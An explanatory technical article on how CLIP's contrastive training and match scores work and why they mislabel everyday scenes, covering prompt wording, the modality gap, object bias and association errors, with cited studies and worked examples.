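# Why CLIP misreads everyday scenes, and how to find out what it associates with a word

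## How CLIP learns to place pictures and text in one space

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers. The other turns text into a list of the same length, and training moves the two lists closer together when the text came with the picture. To label a photograph, a user writes some candidate labels and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. This works on many subjects without further training, but it also mislabels some ordinary pictures. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen table with a laptop, a desk lamp and a pile of letters on it, and the labels "a photo of a kitchen" and "a photo of an office", a CLIP model may choose the office even though the stove and sink are in plain view. Explaining such a mistake requires knowing what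 the two networks compute and what their training rewarded.

### Two encoders and one score

Each of the two networks is an encoder that turns one image or one text into a single vector, called its embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of the image encoder for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. Five were ResNets, a standard kind of convolutional network, and three were Vision Transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and combine information across the patches through many layers. The best version divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and returns 768 numbers, which have to represent the whole scene, however crowded it is.

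The text encoder is a transformer too, with 12 layers and 63 million parameters at its base size. It converts the text to lower case, splits it into word fragments and reads at most 76 of them. Its output at the end-of-text marker represents the whole text.

At this point the two outputs may differ in length and have nothing to do with each other. A linear projection, which is a multiplication by a learned matrix, brings each of them into a shared space. The model then divides each vector by its own length, so that every embedding becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1 and only its direction matters. For an image $x$ with encoder $f$ and matrix $W_I$, and a text $t$ with encoder $g$ and matrix $W_T$:

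$$u = \frac{W_I f(x)}{\lVert W_I f(x)\rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{W_T\, g(t)}{\lVert W_T\, g(t)\rVert}, \qquad s(x,t) = u \cdot v$$

The number $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, also called their cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. From here on, "match score" means this number. The model compares image and text only through this score, and no later stage checks the text against the picture word by word.

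### The contrastive loss on three pairs

Training consists of adjusting both encoders and both matrices so that true image-caption pairs get high match scores and mismatched pairs get low ones. This is contrastive training. The model receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the match score of every image with every caption, $N \times N$ scores in all, of which $N$ belong to true pairs. Radford and colleagues gave the loss as a few lines of pseudocode, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) has it as a formula. With $s_{ij}$ for the match score of image $i$ and caption $j$, it reads:

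$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The first fraction is the true caption's share among all captions in the batch, given the image. The second is the true image's share among all images in the batch, given the caption. The loss is called symmetric because it weights both directions equally. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in match score affect the shares.

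Take a batch of three: a dog on a sofa, the kitchen table from above, and a bicycle against a wall. Their owners posted them with the captions "our dog on the sofa", "working from home today" and "bike for sale". Suppose that partway through training the match scores are these (the numbers are invented for the example):

| | "our dog on the sofa" | "working from home today" | "bike for sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
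| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Kitchen photo | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

With a temperature of 0.07, the scores in the kitchen row become $0.25/0.07$, $0.18/0.07$ and $0.11/0.07$. Exponentiating these and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the true caption a share of 67%, the dog caption 24% and the bicycle caption 9%. The true caption's share is 84% in both the dog and bicycle rows. Down the columns, the true images have shares of 82%, 67% and 87%. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the six shares for true matches, about 0.25. Guessing evenly among three options would give 1.10.

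The next training step raises the match scores on the diagonal and lowers the others, each in proportion to how far its share is from the correct value. In the kitchen row, the true caption's share is 33 points too low, so training raises its score. The dog caption's share is 24 points too high and the bicycle caption's is 9 points too high, so training lowers the dog caption's score much more. Training therefore mostly corrects the mistakes that the current batch makes likely, and it teaches the model almost nothing about distinctions that no pair in the batch tests.

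Changing the temperature $\tau$ changes the shares but not the match scores. At a temperature of 0.01, the true caption in the same kitchen row would get a share of 99.9%. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it along with the model's other parameters, but they capped $1/\tau$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

CLIP's actual batches held 32,768 pairs, so each one contained more than a billion mismatches. OpenAI's launch announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the text that belonged to an image out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. Because the snippets are random, the gist of a picture is usually enough to tell a kitchen from thirty thousand unrelated subjects. A random batch will also seldom hold two captions with the same words in a different order, so training does little to teach word order. Larger batches help somewhat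 because they are more likely to contain similar examples. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a later model from Meta, Bolya, Huang and colleagues doubled the batch from about 32,000 to 64,000 pairs. Scores rose by 0.6 points on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition with 1,000 categories, and by 1.1 points on a group of harder tests. The change also doubled the number of examples the model saw, so some of the gain may have come from the extra examples rather than the harder comparisons.

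### What the captions leave out

The carefully captioned datasets of the time, MS-COCO and Visual Genome, each held roughly 100,000 training photographs. A larger collection had 100 million Flickr images, but many had camera file names for titles. Radford and colleagues kept only the images with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million, so they collected their own dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet.

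OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added word pairs that occur together unusually often, the names of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any missing entries from WordNet, a dictionary of English concepts. Each query could contribute at most 20,000 pairs, which kept the most common subjects from dominating the dataset but could not supply more examples of rare ones. If each pair is counted once, 400 million pairs over 500,000 queries average 800 per query, and at most one query in 25 can have reached the limit. Coverage was bound to be uneven, but nobody outside OpenAI can check by how much because the company never released the dataset.

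The training texts seldom list what is in the picture, because people usually write them to sell something, tell a story or help a search engine. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent encoder from Google DeepMind, gives "giant panda your animal china" as an example of alt text, the short description that web pages attach to an image. A captioning model describes the same picture as a panda bear lying on a branch in a tree. A second model's longer description adds that the panda is napping, that its legs are dangling and that there is greenery all around. All these details are visible in the picture, but training on the alt text alone rewards an encoder only for capturing "panda" and "china". The encoder learns to record the branch only if doing so helps it match some other caption.

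The word "China" can help match a text to its photograph even if nothing in the photograph shows China. The loss rewards whatever makes the true text easier to pick out, whether or not it describes the picture, and a country, a mood or a reason for posting can help as much as an object can. In the batch of three, training pulled a picture of a kitchen towards "working from home today". If enough pictures of laptops on kitchen tables come with text about work, the direction for "office" in the shared space will end up close to such pictures.

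### Why OpenAI did not train CLIP to write captions

Before turning to contrastive training, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an image network together with a transformer that had to produce the caption word by word. The transformer had 63 million parameters and already used twice the computation of the image encoder. A much simpler system, which predicted only which words occur in the caption and ignored their order (a bag-of-words encoding), learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times faster.

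They attributed this to the messiness of the text. Many different descriptions, comments and asides can accompany one picture, so predicting the exact words is hard, and much of the effort goes into wording that has little to do with what the picture shows. Both systems still had to predict words. The researchers then kept the bag-of-words text encoding but replaced word prediction with the contrastive task of finding which whole text went with which image, for a further fourfold gain in efficiency. OpenAI reports that the contrastive objective was four to ten times more efficient in small and medium experiments, and that replacing the ResNet with a Vision Transformer brought another threefold gain.

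The threefold lead was measured on ImageNet, which tests whether a system can name one object in a picture. A system can ignore the difference between a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog and lose nothing on that test. The lead therefore shows that learning word order was an inefficient way to learn to name objects, but it doesn't measure how useful word order is for describing a scene. The finished CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, which can take word order into account. The efficiency results explain only why OpenAI stopped training the model to reproduce that order.

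### How label texts become a classifier

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairing and never on sorting pictures into categories, but sorting comes almost for free. The user writes each category as a text and runs the texts through the text encoder. The model then computes the match score of the image with each text and returns the label with the highest. This is zero-shot classification, and the list of candidate texts is the label set. To get probabilities, one applies the same operation as in training:

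$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s(x,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(x,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $t_k$ is the text for label $k$. The sum runs only over the label set, so the result depends on which labels the user included. The formula also makes small differences in similarity look large. If the kitchen photograph scores 0.24 with "a photo of an office" and 0.23 with "a photo of a kitchen", a temperature of 0.01 turns those scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%.

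*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) calls the text embeddings "class prototypes", which is a helpful way to picture them. Each label is one point on the sphere, and an image gets the label of the nearest point. Radford and colleagues instead describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier. They treat each training batch as a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each defined by a sentence and illustrated by a single picture. On that view, zero-shot classification is the same task with a shorter list of classes.

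The wording of the labels affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare class name is often ambiguous. In ImageNet, "crane" can mean a machine or a bird, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a dog, but the text encoder could place it with athletes. Single words are also rare in the training data, where the text is usually a sentence. A prompt template addresses both problems by putting the label in a standard phrase. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" for the pet dataset and used "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images. For pictures of writing, putting the text in quotation marks helped.

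OpenAI also combined templates. On ImageNet, it embedded each label in 80 different phrases, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", and averaged the 80 embeddings into one, which raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, using templates and averaging their embeddings added almost 5 points on average, about as much as a fourfold increase in computation. The pictures and the network's weights stayed the same, so some wrong labels result from how the text was phrased. OpenAI concedes that finding a good phrasing sometimes takes trial and error.

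### Linear probes

A second way to get a label from an embedding is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings with labelled examples. It tests whether a piece of information can be read from the embeddings, and it does not use the text encoder. If a probe can separate kitchens from offices where the label texts cannot, the image embeddings contain the distinction, and the problem is how the text embeddings align with them.

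On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the full set of labels. It came within 3 points on only five datasets, and both methods exceeded 90% on all five. So the embeddings usually contain more information than the label texts bring out, but that explains only part of the gap. OpenAI reports that fitting a classifier on ImageNet improved accuracy there by almost 10% but didn't improve average accuracy across seven other datasets that test robustness, so part of what the classifier learned was evidently specific to ImageNet.

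On average, CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which defines each class by text alone, matched a linear classifier trained on four labelled examples per class. On ImageNet, the linear classifier needed sixteen examples per class to match it. This is probably because a word can specify a concept directly, whereas a picture contains many things, any of which could be the intended concept. On flower species and one set of satellite images, however, a linear classifier trained on one example per class did better than the zero-shot classifier.

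More recent work suggests that training methods can also match on one measure and differ on the other. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents an image-text model that learns without mismatched pairs and compares it with CLIP and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP described below, using the same network and the same modest dataset. In linear probes on ImageNet, the three models scored practically the same, at 31.8 to 31.9%. These scores are low because the training run was small. With more data, the models still performed equally well in the probes, but the contrastive models, CLIP and SigLIP, did better at zero-shot classification. If that result holds up, the benefit of contrastive training is mainly that it connects images to text.

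### From the results of 2021 to current models

In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of them. The right label was among CLIP's first five choices 95% of the time. On SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, it reached 58.5%, so it mislabelled about four scenes in ten. The previous system of this kind, Visual N-Grams from 2017, had reached 11.5% on ImageNet and 23.0% on SUN. Radford and colleagues warn against using these scores to compare the methods, since CLIP had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training computation. When they trained a small CLIP on the dataset used for Visual N-Grams, it matched the older system's ImageNet result within a day on one graphics processor.

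Those figures are history now. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation that keeps CLIP's loss and replaces the secret data with published collections of up to two billion pairs. SigLIP, from Google, changes the loss. Where CLIP makes the captions in a row compete for one share, SigLIP asks of each cell in the table separately whether image and text belong together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-z_{ij}\,(s_{ij}/\tau + b)\right)}$$

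Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset that compensates for mismatched pairs far outnumbering true ones. The batch of three gives nine yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing of a picture with a text. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the change makes training more stable and removes its dependence on the batch size.

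Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept the sigmoid loss and added to it. During training a decoder attached to the image encoder has to write captions and to locate the regions that phrases refer to; the released model does without it. In the last fifth of training the encoder must also match the features of a full image from a partial view, and fill in the features of hidden patches. The data are ten billion images with twelve billion alt texts in 109 languages, with 90% of the training pairs from English-language pages. Their comparison includes all four families at the same network size (ViT-B/16) and resolution (224 pixels), in percent:

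| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | COCO, right photo ranked first for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 55.3 | 33.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.2 | 56.0 | 42.3 |
| SigLIP | 76.2 | 70.7 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 52.1 |

ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on ObjectNet, and Bolya and colleagues report that their largest model, with two billion parameters, does better still on zero-shot image tasks. COCO scores, in the last column, have risen the most, by 19 points from CLIP to SigLIP 2, but they started far lower and are still well behind the other two. COCO pairs photographs of everyday scenes with sentences that people wrote to describe them. Given one of these sentences, the largest SigLIP 2 ranks the right photograph first 56.1% of the time. Some of the misses are harmless, because one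 sentence can fit several pictures. Even so, finding the picture that fits a full sentence remains much harder for these models than naming the object in a picture, which is nearly solved.

Such encoders are now often used inside other systems. They are used to search images by text and as the starting point for programs that outline or locate objects, and the image generator Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Chatbots that accept images commonly pass the outputs of such an encoder to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well they perform in that role, and variants of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places. However, the language model usually receives the encoder's outputs for separate patches of the image, not the single embedding used in zero-shot classification. Bolya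 and colleagues also found that the features most useful to a language model came from the middle layers of their network rather than its final output. A fault in CLIP's match scores is therefore a reason to test a chatbot that uses CLIP for the same fault, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot has it.

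## What a match score means

Suppose a photograph shows a desk in the corner of a bedroom, with a laptop, a lamp, two mugs, a plate with crumbs and a stack of bills on it. The foot of the bed is just visible at the edge of the picture. A CLIP model compares the photograph with the text "office" and returns a match score of 0.28. This score is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and the text embedding, not a degree of confidence that the room is an office. "Office" will be the top match if it scores higher than the other labels, even though the room is a bedroom.

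A label with a high match score therefore may not win, and the winning label may not have a high score or describe the scene correctly. A misclassification occurs when a wrong label gets the highest match score. A misrepresentation occurs when the embedding, or its match with text, loses or distorts something in the scene, whether or not the top label is right.

### One desk and two label sets

A user wants to know what room the desk is in, so they give CLIP the labels "office", "kitchen" and "bedroom", and later add "a desk with a laptop". The match scores below are made-up examples. To turn them into percentages, CLIP multiplies them by 100 (a temperature of 0.01) and applies the softmax formula given earlier.

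| Label | Match score | Share among three labels | Share among four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a desk with a laptop" | 0.30 | not offered | 86.7% |
| "office" | 0.28 | 87.9% | 11.7% |
| "kitchen" | 0.26 | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| "bedroom" | 0.22 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

"Office" drops from about 88% to about 12%, although neither the photograph nor its match score with "office" has changed, because the percentage is a share among the labels supplied. It would also stay the same if all the match scores rose or fell by the same amount, so it doesn't measure how well any label fits. If the user had supplied only "office" and "kitchen", "office" would have ranked first with 88%, and the answer would have been wrong however good the embedding was.

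The photograph shows a desk in a bedroom, and the model misclassifies it when given three labels. With four, the top-scoring label is correct, so an accuracy figure would count the result as a success. But the false label "kitchen" still scores higher than "bedroom", so the match scores still misrepresent the room. A linear probe could help to show whether the error comes from the image embedding or the label text.

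Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured the same effect on real pictures. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images in 100 classes, which fall into 20 groups of five. When a CLIP model had to choose among the five insect names, it labelled 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. When the list also contained the other 95 names, its accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer list offers more ways to be wrong, but its size varied greatly. Accuracy fell by only about half a point on flowers and by 21 points on medium-sized mammals. Adding just three names chosen to cause errors was enough to reduce accuracy severely. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors to label texts whose embeddings lie too close together, so that a new name can easily score higher than the right one. Adding labels to a list,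 as researchers do when they audit how CLIP labels photographs of people, therefore also changes the results for the labels that were already there.

### Ambiguous, general and detailed labels

Ambiguous words like "crane" and "mouse" can make match scores misleading. The label "a photo of a mouse" has the same embedding whether CLIP compares it with a picture of a desk or a barn. If that embedding is closer to pictures of animals, the label may get a low score for the desk picture even though a computer mouse is next to the laptop.

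A label can also be too general, even when it is unambiguous. A leopard is a feline, a mammal and an animal, and a model that related these concepts consistently would recognise it under each name. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, tested this by adding 820 broader labels from WordNet to ImageNet's 1,000 specific ones. They ranked the photographs for each broader label in two ways. One ranking used each photograph's match score with the broad name, such as "feline". The other used its highest match score with any of the specific names under the broad one, such as "lion", "tiger" and "leopard". They compared the two methods by mean average precision, which is 100% if, for every label, all the photographs that fit it rank above all those that don't.

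A large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) scored 33.6% with the broad names and 72.3% with the specific names in their place. The largest OpenCLIP model had an even wider gap, 32.7% against 74.9%, so a bigger model and more data did not solve the problem. The specific names gave better results for 775 of the 820 broad names. The test somewhat favours the specific names, because every feline in ImageNet belongs to a kind on the list, and a real photo collection would contain others.

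Even so, the training text seems to matter a good deal. People who post a picture of a leopard tend to write "leopard". In the captions that OpenCLIP learned from, Xu and colleagues found specific names more often than general ones, though very specialised names were also rare. The rarer a broad name was compared with the names below it, the more the model's performance tended to drop when it used the broad name (a correlation of 0.43). A contrastive model trained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection that includes many broad categories, reached 38.2% with the broad names, more than any CLIP or OpenCLIP model in the test. So for the desk, "furniture" may be a worse label than "desk", although both are true.

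The amount of detail in a text affects its score too. Xu and colleagues took photographs from COCO and had CLIP rank correct texts for each one against 100 false texts. Some of the false texts were captions of random other photographs. Others were true captions of the same photograph in which the researchers had replaced one noun with an object that wasn't there. The results for a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), again in mean average precision, were:

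| Correct text | Against captions of random photographs | Against captions with one wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Caption written for the photograph | 94.8% | 28.1% |
| Long, detailed description | 81.3% | 13.6% |
| List of the labelled objects | 74.4% | 7.2% |
| One labelled object ("a photo of a dog") | 55.7% | 4.5% |

With one correct text among 101, a random order averages about 5%. The short, true label did no better than that against captions containing an error, so the false captions must usually have scored higher, probably because they resemble the training captions in length and style and get most of the scene right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly measure similarity rather than correctness. For example, "A desk in an office with a laptop, a lamp and a cat" could score higher than "a photo of a lamp" on the bedroom photograph, even though it has no cat.

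Further training on such hard texts helped with the kinds of text it included, raising the score of single labels against faulty captions from 4.5% to 29.1%. But the model became slightly worse than the original CLIP at telling long descriptions, which the training had left out, from captions of random photographs.

### Small rephrasings

Users also vary their wording without intending a different meaning. Tran and Rossetto tested the effect of such changes in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), using 190 queries from a video search competition and about a million still frames from web videos. Seven models, most of them OpenCLIP variants, ranked the frames by match score for each query and for altered versions of it. The light alterations were typos and changes to punctuation or case. Heavier ones cut the query down to its nouns or keywords, sometimes in shuffled order. Others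 replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole query.

Tran and Rossetto compared pairs of rankings by measuring how much the top results overlapped at every depth, with the most weight on the highest places. They call the disagreement instability. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common, and its estimated baseline across the experiments was 0.57. Paraphrases, synonyms and shortened queries changed the rankings most. Removing words from a query had more effect than shuffling the words that remained. Changing case had no effect on most of the models, but adding a full stop at the end of a query changed the results.

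A second measure, brittleness, relates instability to how far the text embedding moved:

$$\text{brittleness} = \log\left(\text{instability} \times \frac{\text{average distance between two queries}}{\text{distance between the query and its altered version}}\right)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that adding a full stop moves a query's embedding by a twentieth of the usual distance between two queries and produces an instability of 0.2. The product inside the logarithm is then 4. If a paraphrase moves the embedding by half the usual distance and produces an instability of 0.7, the product is only 1.4. The light edits came out worst on this measure because they changed the rankings more than such small movements would suggest. However, instability cannot exceed 1, so an edit that moves the embedding a long way can never get a high brittleness value, which makes the measure somewhat lopsided.

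Two models held up better than the rest on both measures, though both were still affected. One had received extra training on altered characters, and the other used a large language model as its text encoder. The study does not check whether the new results were worse, and among a million frames many will be about equally good. Because it compares rankings of images, it also does not estimate how often a rephrasing would change the winning label for a single photograph. But a small change in score could displace a label that leads by only 0.02, as "office" does over "kitchen".

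### The gap between images and texts

The scores in the desk example are all below 0.31. Scores this low are normal for CLIP, even when a text partly describes the picture, because image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022), where "modality" means the kind of data, image or text. They embedded 5,000 photographs from COCO with their captions, averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately, and found a distance of 0.82 between the two averages. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, so this distance could be at most 2.

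A simplified case shows why such a gap can exist without ruining classification. Suppose that one coordinate is $c$ for every image and $-c$ for every text, and that the other coordinates, written $u'$ and $v'$, hold the content. Then:

$$\text{image and text: } u\cdot v = u'\cdot v' - c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{two images: } u_1\cdot u_2 = u_1'\cdot u_2' + c^2$$

Every label's score drops by the same $c^2$, so the winning label and the percentages don't change. If this coordinate accounted for the whole distance of 0.82, $c$ would be 0.41. Scores between an image and a text would then be 0.17 lower than they would be based on content alone, and scores between two images would be 0.17 higher. A match score of 0.30 may therefore be good for a photograph and a caption but poor for two photographs. Researchers who use words to probe what a model associates with a picture have to correct for this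 offset.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to both the starting point and the training. A network with random weights sends all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and separate networks start with different cones. To test the effect of the starting point, they trained one small model from an ordinary random start and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated onto the image embeddings. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second, so training at CLIP's low temperature opened a gap even where there had been almost none. Fine-tuning CLIP at much higher temperatures shrank or closed CLIP's gap.

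In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) propose a deeper cause, which is that a picture contains far more information than its caption. The image encoder has to place the desk photograph near its caption without access to the caption, which might mention the laptop, the mugs or the bills. Since it cannot match every possible caption closely, training can raise the scores of true pairs only so far. Training can still lower the scores of mismatched pairs, and pushing images and texts apart helps with that.

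They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. They kept the pictures the same and changed only the captions, which named the digit and anywhere from a few to all of these properties. The more properties the captions named, the smaller the gap and the more accurate the model. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it started large, which the cone explanation does not predict. With 12 million real image-text pairs, deleting half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap.

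The cause of the modality gap is still disputed. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in an idealised simulation without the usually suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and too little training, and notes that most of the evidence comes from small numbers of examples. Schrodi and colleagues have the strongest case that captions contribute to the gap, because they changed only the captions, but their result doesn't rule out the other causes.

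It is also unclear how much harm the gap does. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but this was probably because they were larger models with more training data. After adjusting for such differences, smaller gaps went with better performance. Two coordinates were enough to tell images from texts perfectly, but trying to close the gap after training by setting the most divergent coordinates to zero made performance drop sharply before it partly recovered. Real embeddings are therefore more complicated than the simplified case above. Schrodi and colleagues also compared which classes lie near each other as pictures and as words. In most of their tests, the two orderings agreed about as well as random ones would. So even if "kitchen" and "office" have similar text embeddings, photographs of kitchens and offices may not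 have similar image embeddings.

### Objects over attributes

Sparse captions have a second effect, according to Schrodi and colleagues. An encoder that cannot know what the caption will mention does best to emphasise what captions usually mention, and that is typically the main object. They measured this bias by comparing embeddings:

$$\text{object bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{same object}} - \bar{s}_{\text{different object}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{same attribute}} - \bar{s}_{\text{different attribute}}\right)$$

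Each $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine similarity between images that do or do not share an object or an attribute, such as a colour. A positive result means sharing an object raises the similarity of two images more than sharing an attribute does. Most of the 98 models had a positive result, though it was lower for models trained on very large datasets.

CLIP is biased towards objects because a caption is more likely to mention an object in the picture than an attribute. A caption for the desk photograph will probably include "desk" and probably leave out the colour of the mugs. The bias doesn't come from object words being more common overall, since attribute words were more frequent in the two billion captions of LAION-2B. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed the effect of what captions mention by training five models on the digits, each with captions that always mentioned a different property.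 Every model became biased towards that property, whether it was colour, thickness or something else.

They found no clear link, however, between a model's object bias and its accuracy at recognising attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too. The bias therefore describes what dominates an embedding, but it poorly predicts which attributes a model will get wrong.

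### Whether two photographs can be compared directly

The formula for object bias uses similarities between images, which some researchers distrust. Contrastive training compares images only with texts, so it doesn't directly push the embeddings of similar photographs together. If two photographs both score 0.28 with "office", each image embedding is about 74 degrees from the text embedding, but the two image embeddings could be identical or almost 148 degrees apart.

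In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are unreliable. To avoid comparing two images directly, they converted one into text. They kept both encoders fixed and adjusted an invented word in the phrase "a photo of …" until the phrase's embedding was as close as possible to the image's. Searching for similar pictures with this phrase worked better than searching with the image itself. Accuracy fell when they did the reverse in zero-shot classification, replacing the usual comparison of an image and a text with one between two images or two texts.

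Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the geometric argument considers only one text, whereas training compares each image with a great many. In a space of 512 dimensions, take 512 texts that point in independent directions and put their embeddings in a matrix $T$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ list the match scores of two photographs with these texts, there is only one possible embedding for each photograph, and the similarity between the two follows:

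$$u_1 = T^{-1}s_1, \qquad u_2 = T^{-1}s_2, \qquad u_1\cdot u_2 = (T^{-1}s_1)\cdot(T^{-1}s_2)$$

This answers the claim that image similarities are arbitrary, but it does not prove that they are good. They can only be as good as the match scores they follow from, and training depends only on how those scores compare with one another.

In Herzog and Wang's experiments on an easy set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP reached 99.3% mean average precision when the query was a text and 87.1% when it was another photograph. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders trained on images alone, scored even lower with photographs as queries, at 81.8% and 84.3%, although earlier work had taken CLIP's lower score with photographs as a sign of the fault. Herzog and Wang argue that photographs score lower because they are ambiguous queries. A cat on a red sofa resembles a dog on a red sofa in one respect and a cat in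 a garden in another, and the photograph doesn't indicate which respect the user has in mind.

If so, specifying the respect in which images are compared should help. Herzog and Wang kept only the directions in which the text embeddings of ImageNet class names vary most, and compared photographs along those. This raised a large CLIP model's average precision over 13 datasets from 53.7% to 61.3%, compared with 57.0% for the invented-word method. It made results slightly worse for finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, where the main object is irrelevant. It helped SigLIP and SigLIP 2 about equally, although only SigLIP 2 has an image-to-image objective.

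One result fits this account less well. On a standard test of finding images of the same Oxford landmark, DINOv3 scored 91.4% and the large CLIP model 57.1%. Ambiguity can't explain the gap, because the queries in this test are not ambiguous. The missing image-to-image objective may not explain it either, since SigLIP 2 scored barely higher than SigLIP. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments remove evidence for the fault but don't prove that it doesn't exist. *IsoCLIP* (2026), published in the same month, still treats the fault as real and locates it in the matrices that project the two encoders' outputs into the shared space.

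If the bedroom desk and another photograph of a desk have a low similarity, Mistretta and colleagues would say that the number may be an accident of training and that it would be safer to compare the photographs by way of text. Herzog and Wang would say that it reflects a real difference between the pictures, though perhaps only in the lighting or the background, so anyone interested in the desks should compare the embeddings along directions that distinguish furniture.

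## Guessing an object from what usually appears with it

CLIP may give a photograph of a laid table a high match score with "fork" because it has recognised a fork in the picture. It may also do so when the picture shows only a plate, a knife and a napkin, because these usually come with forks. This is association, in which one concept raises the match score of another whether or not the other is present. The score alone doesn't show which has happened. This is a problem for image classifiers that explain their decisions by listing the concepts CLIP finds in a picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that in such systems CLIP wrongly predicts that concepts are present or absent, so the listed reasons may not be in the picture.

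Association can affect a label in two ways. If the text doesn't specify something, such as an object's colour, the model may fill it in with a concept from elsewhere in the picture. The model may also use the background as evidence for what the object is.

### Purple lemons

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, making 494 pairs, and had CLIP name the colour of one item in each pair. For a lemon next to an eggplant, CLIP chose red, yellow, purple, green or orange to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is". This is zero-shot classification with five labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

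With a single object in the picture, CLIP named the right colour 93% of the time. With two objects, it was right only 1% of the time, far less often than if it had guessed. In 93% of the pairs it gave the colour of the other object, calling the lemon purple and the eggplant yellow. Placing one object above the other or making one larger hardly changed the results.

Yamada and colleagues explain the result by bag-of-words behaviour, or what they call a "bag of concepts". The picture contains lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and, because lemons are nearly always yellow, for the yellow as well. That leaves the eggplant, and of the five colours "purple" accounts for it best. A simplified calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that "lemon" and "yellow" share one direction in the embedding space and that "eggplant" and "purple" share another,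 at right angles to the first. The picture contains both, so its embedding lies halfway between them:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad v_{\text{yellow lemon}} = (1,0), \qquad v_{\text{purple lemon}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$$

"Yellow lemon" then gets a match score of 0.71, and "purple lemon" gets 1. Real words don't overlap this completely, but in both cases the false text scores higher because it covers more of the picture.

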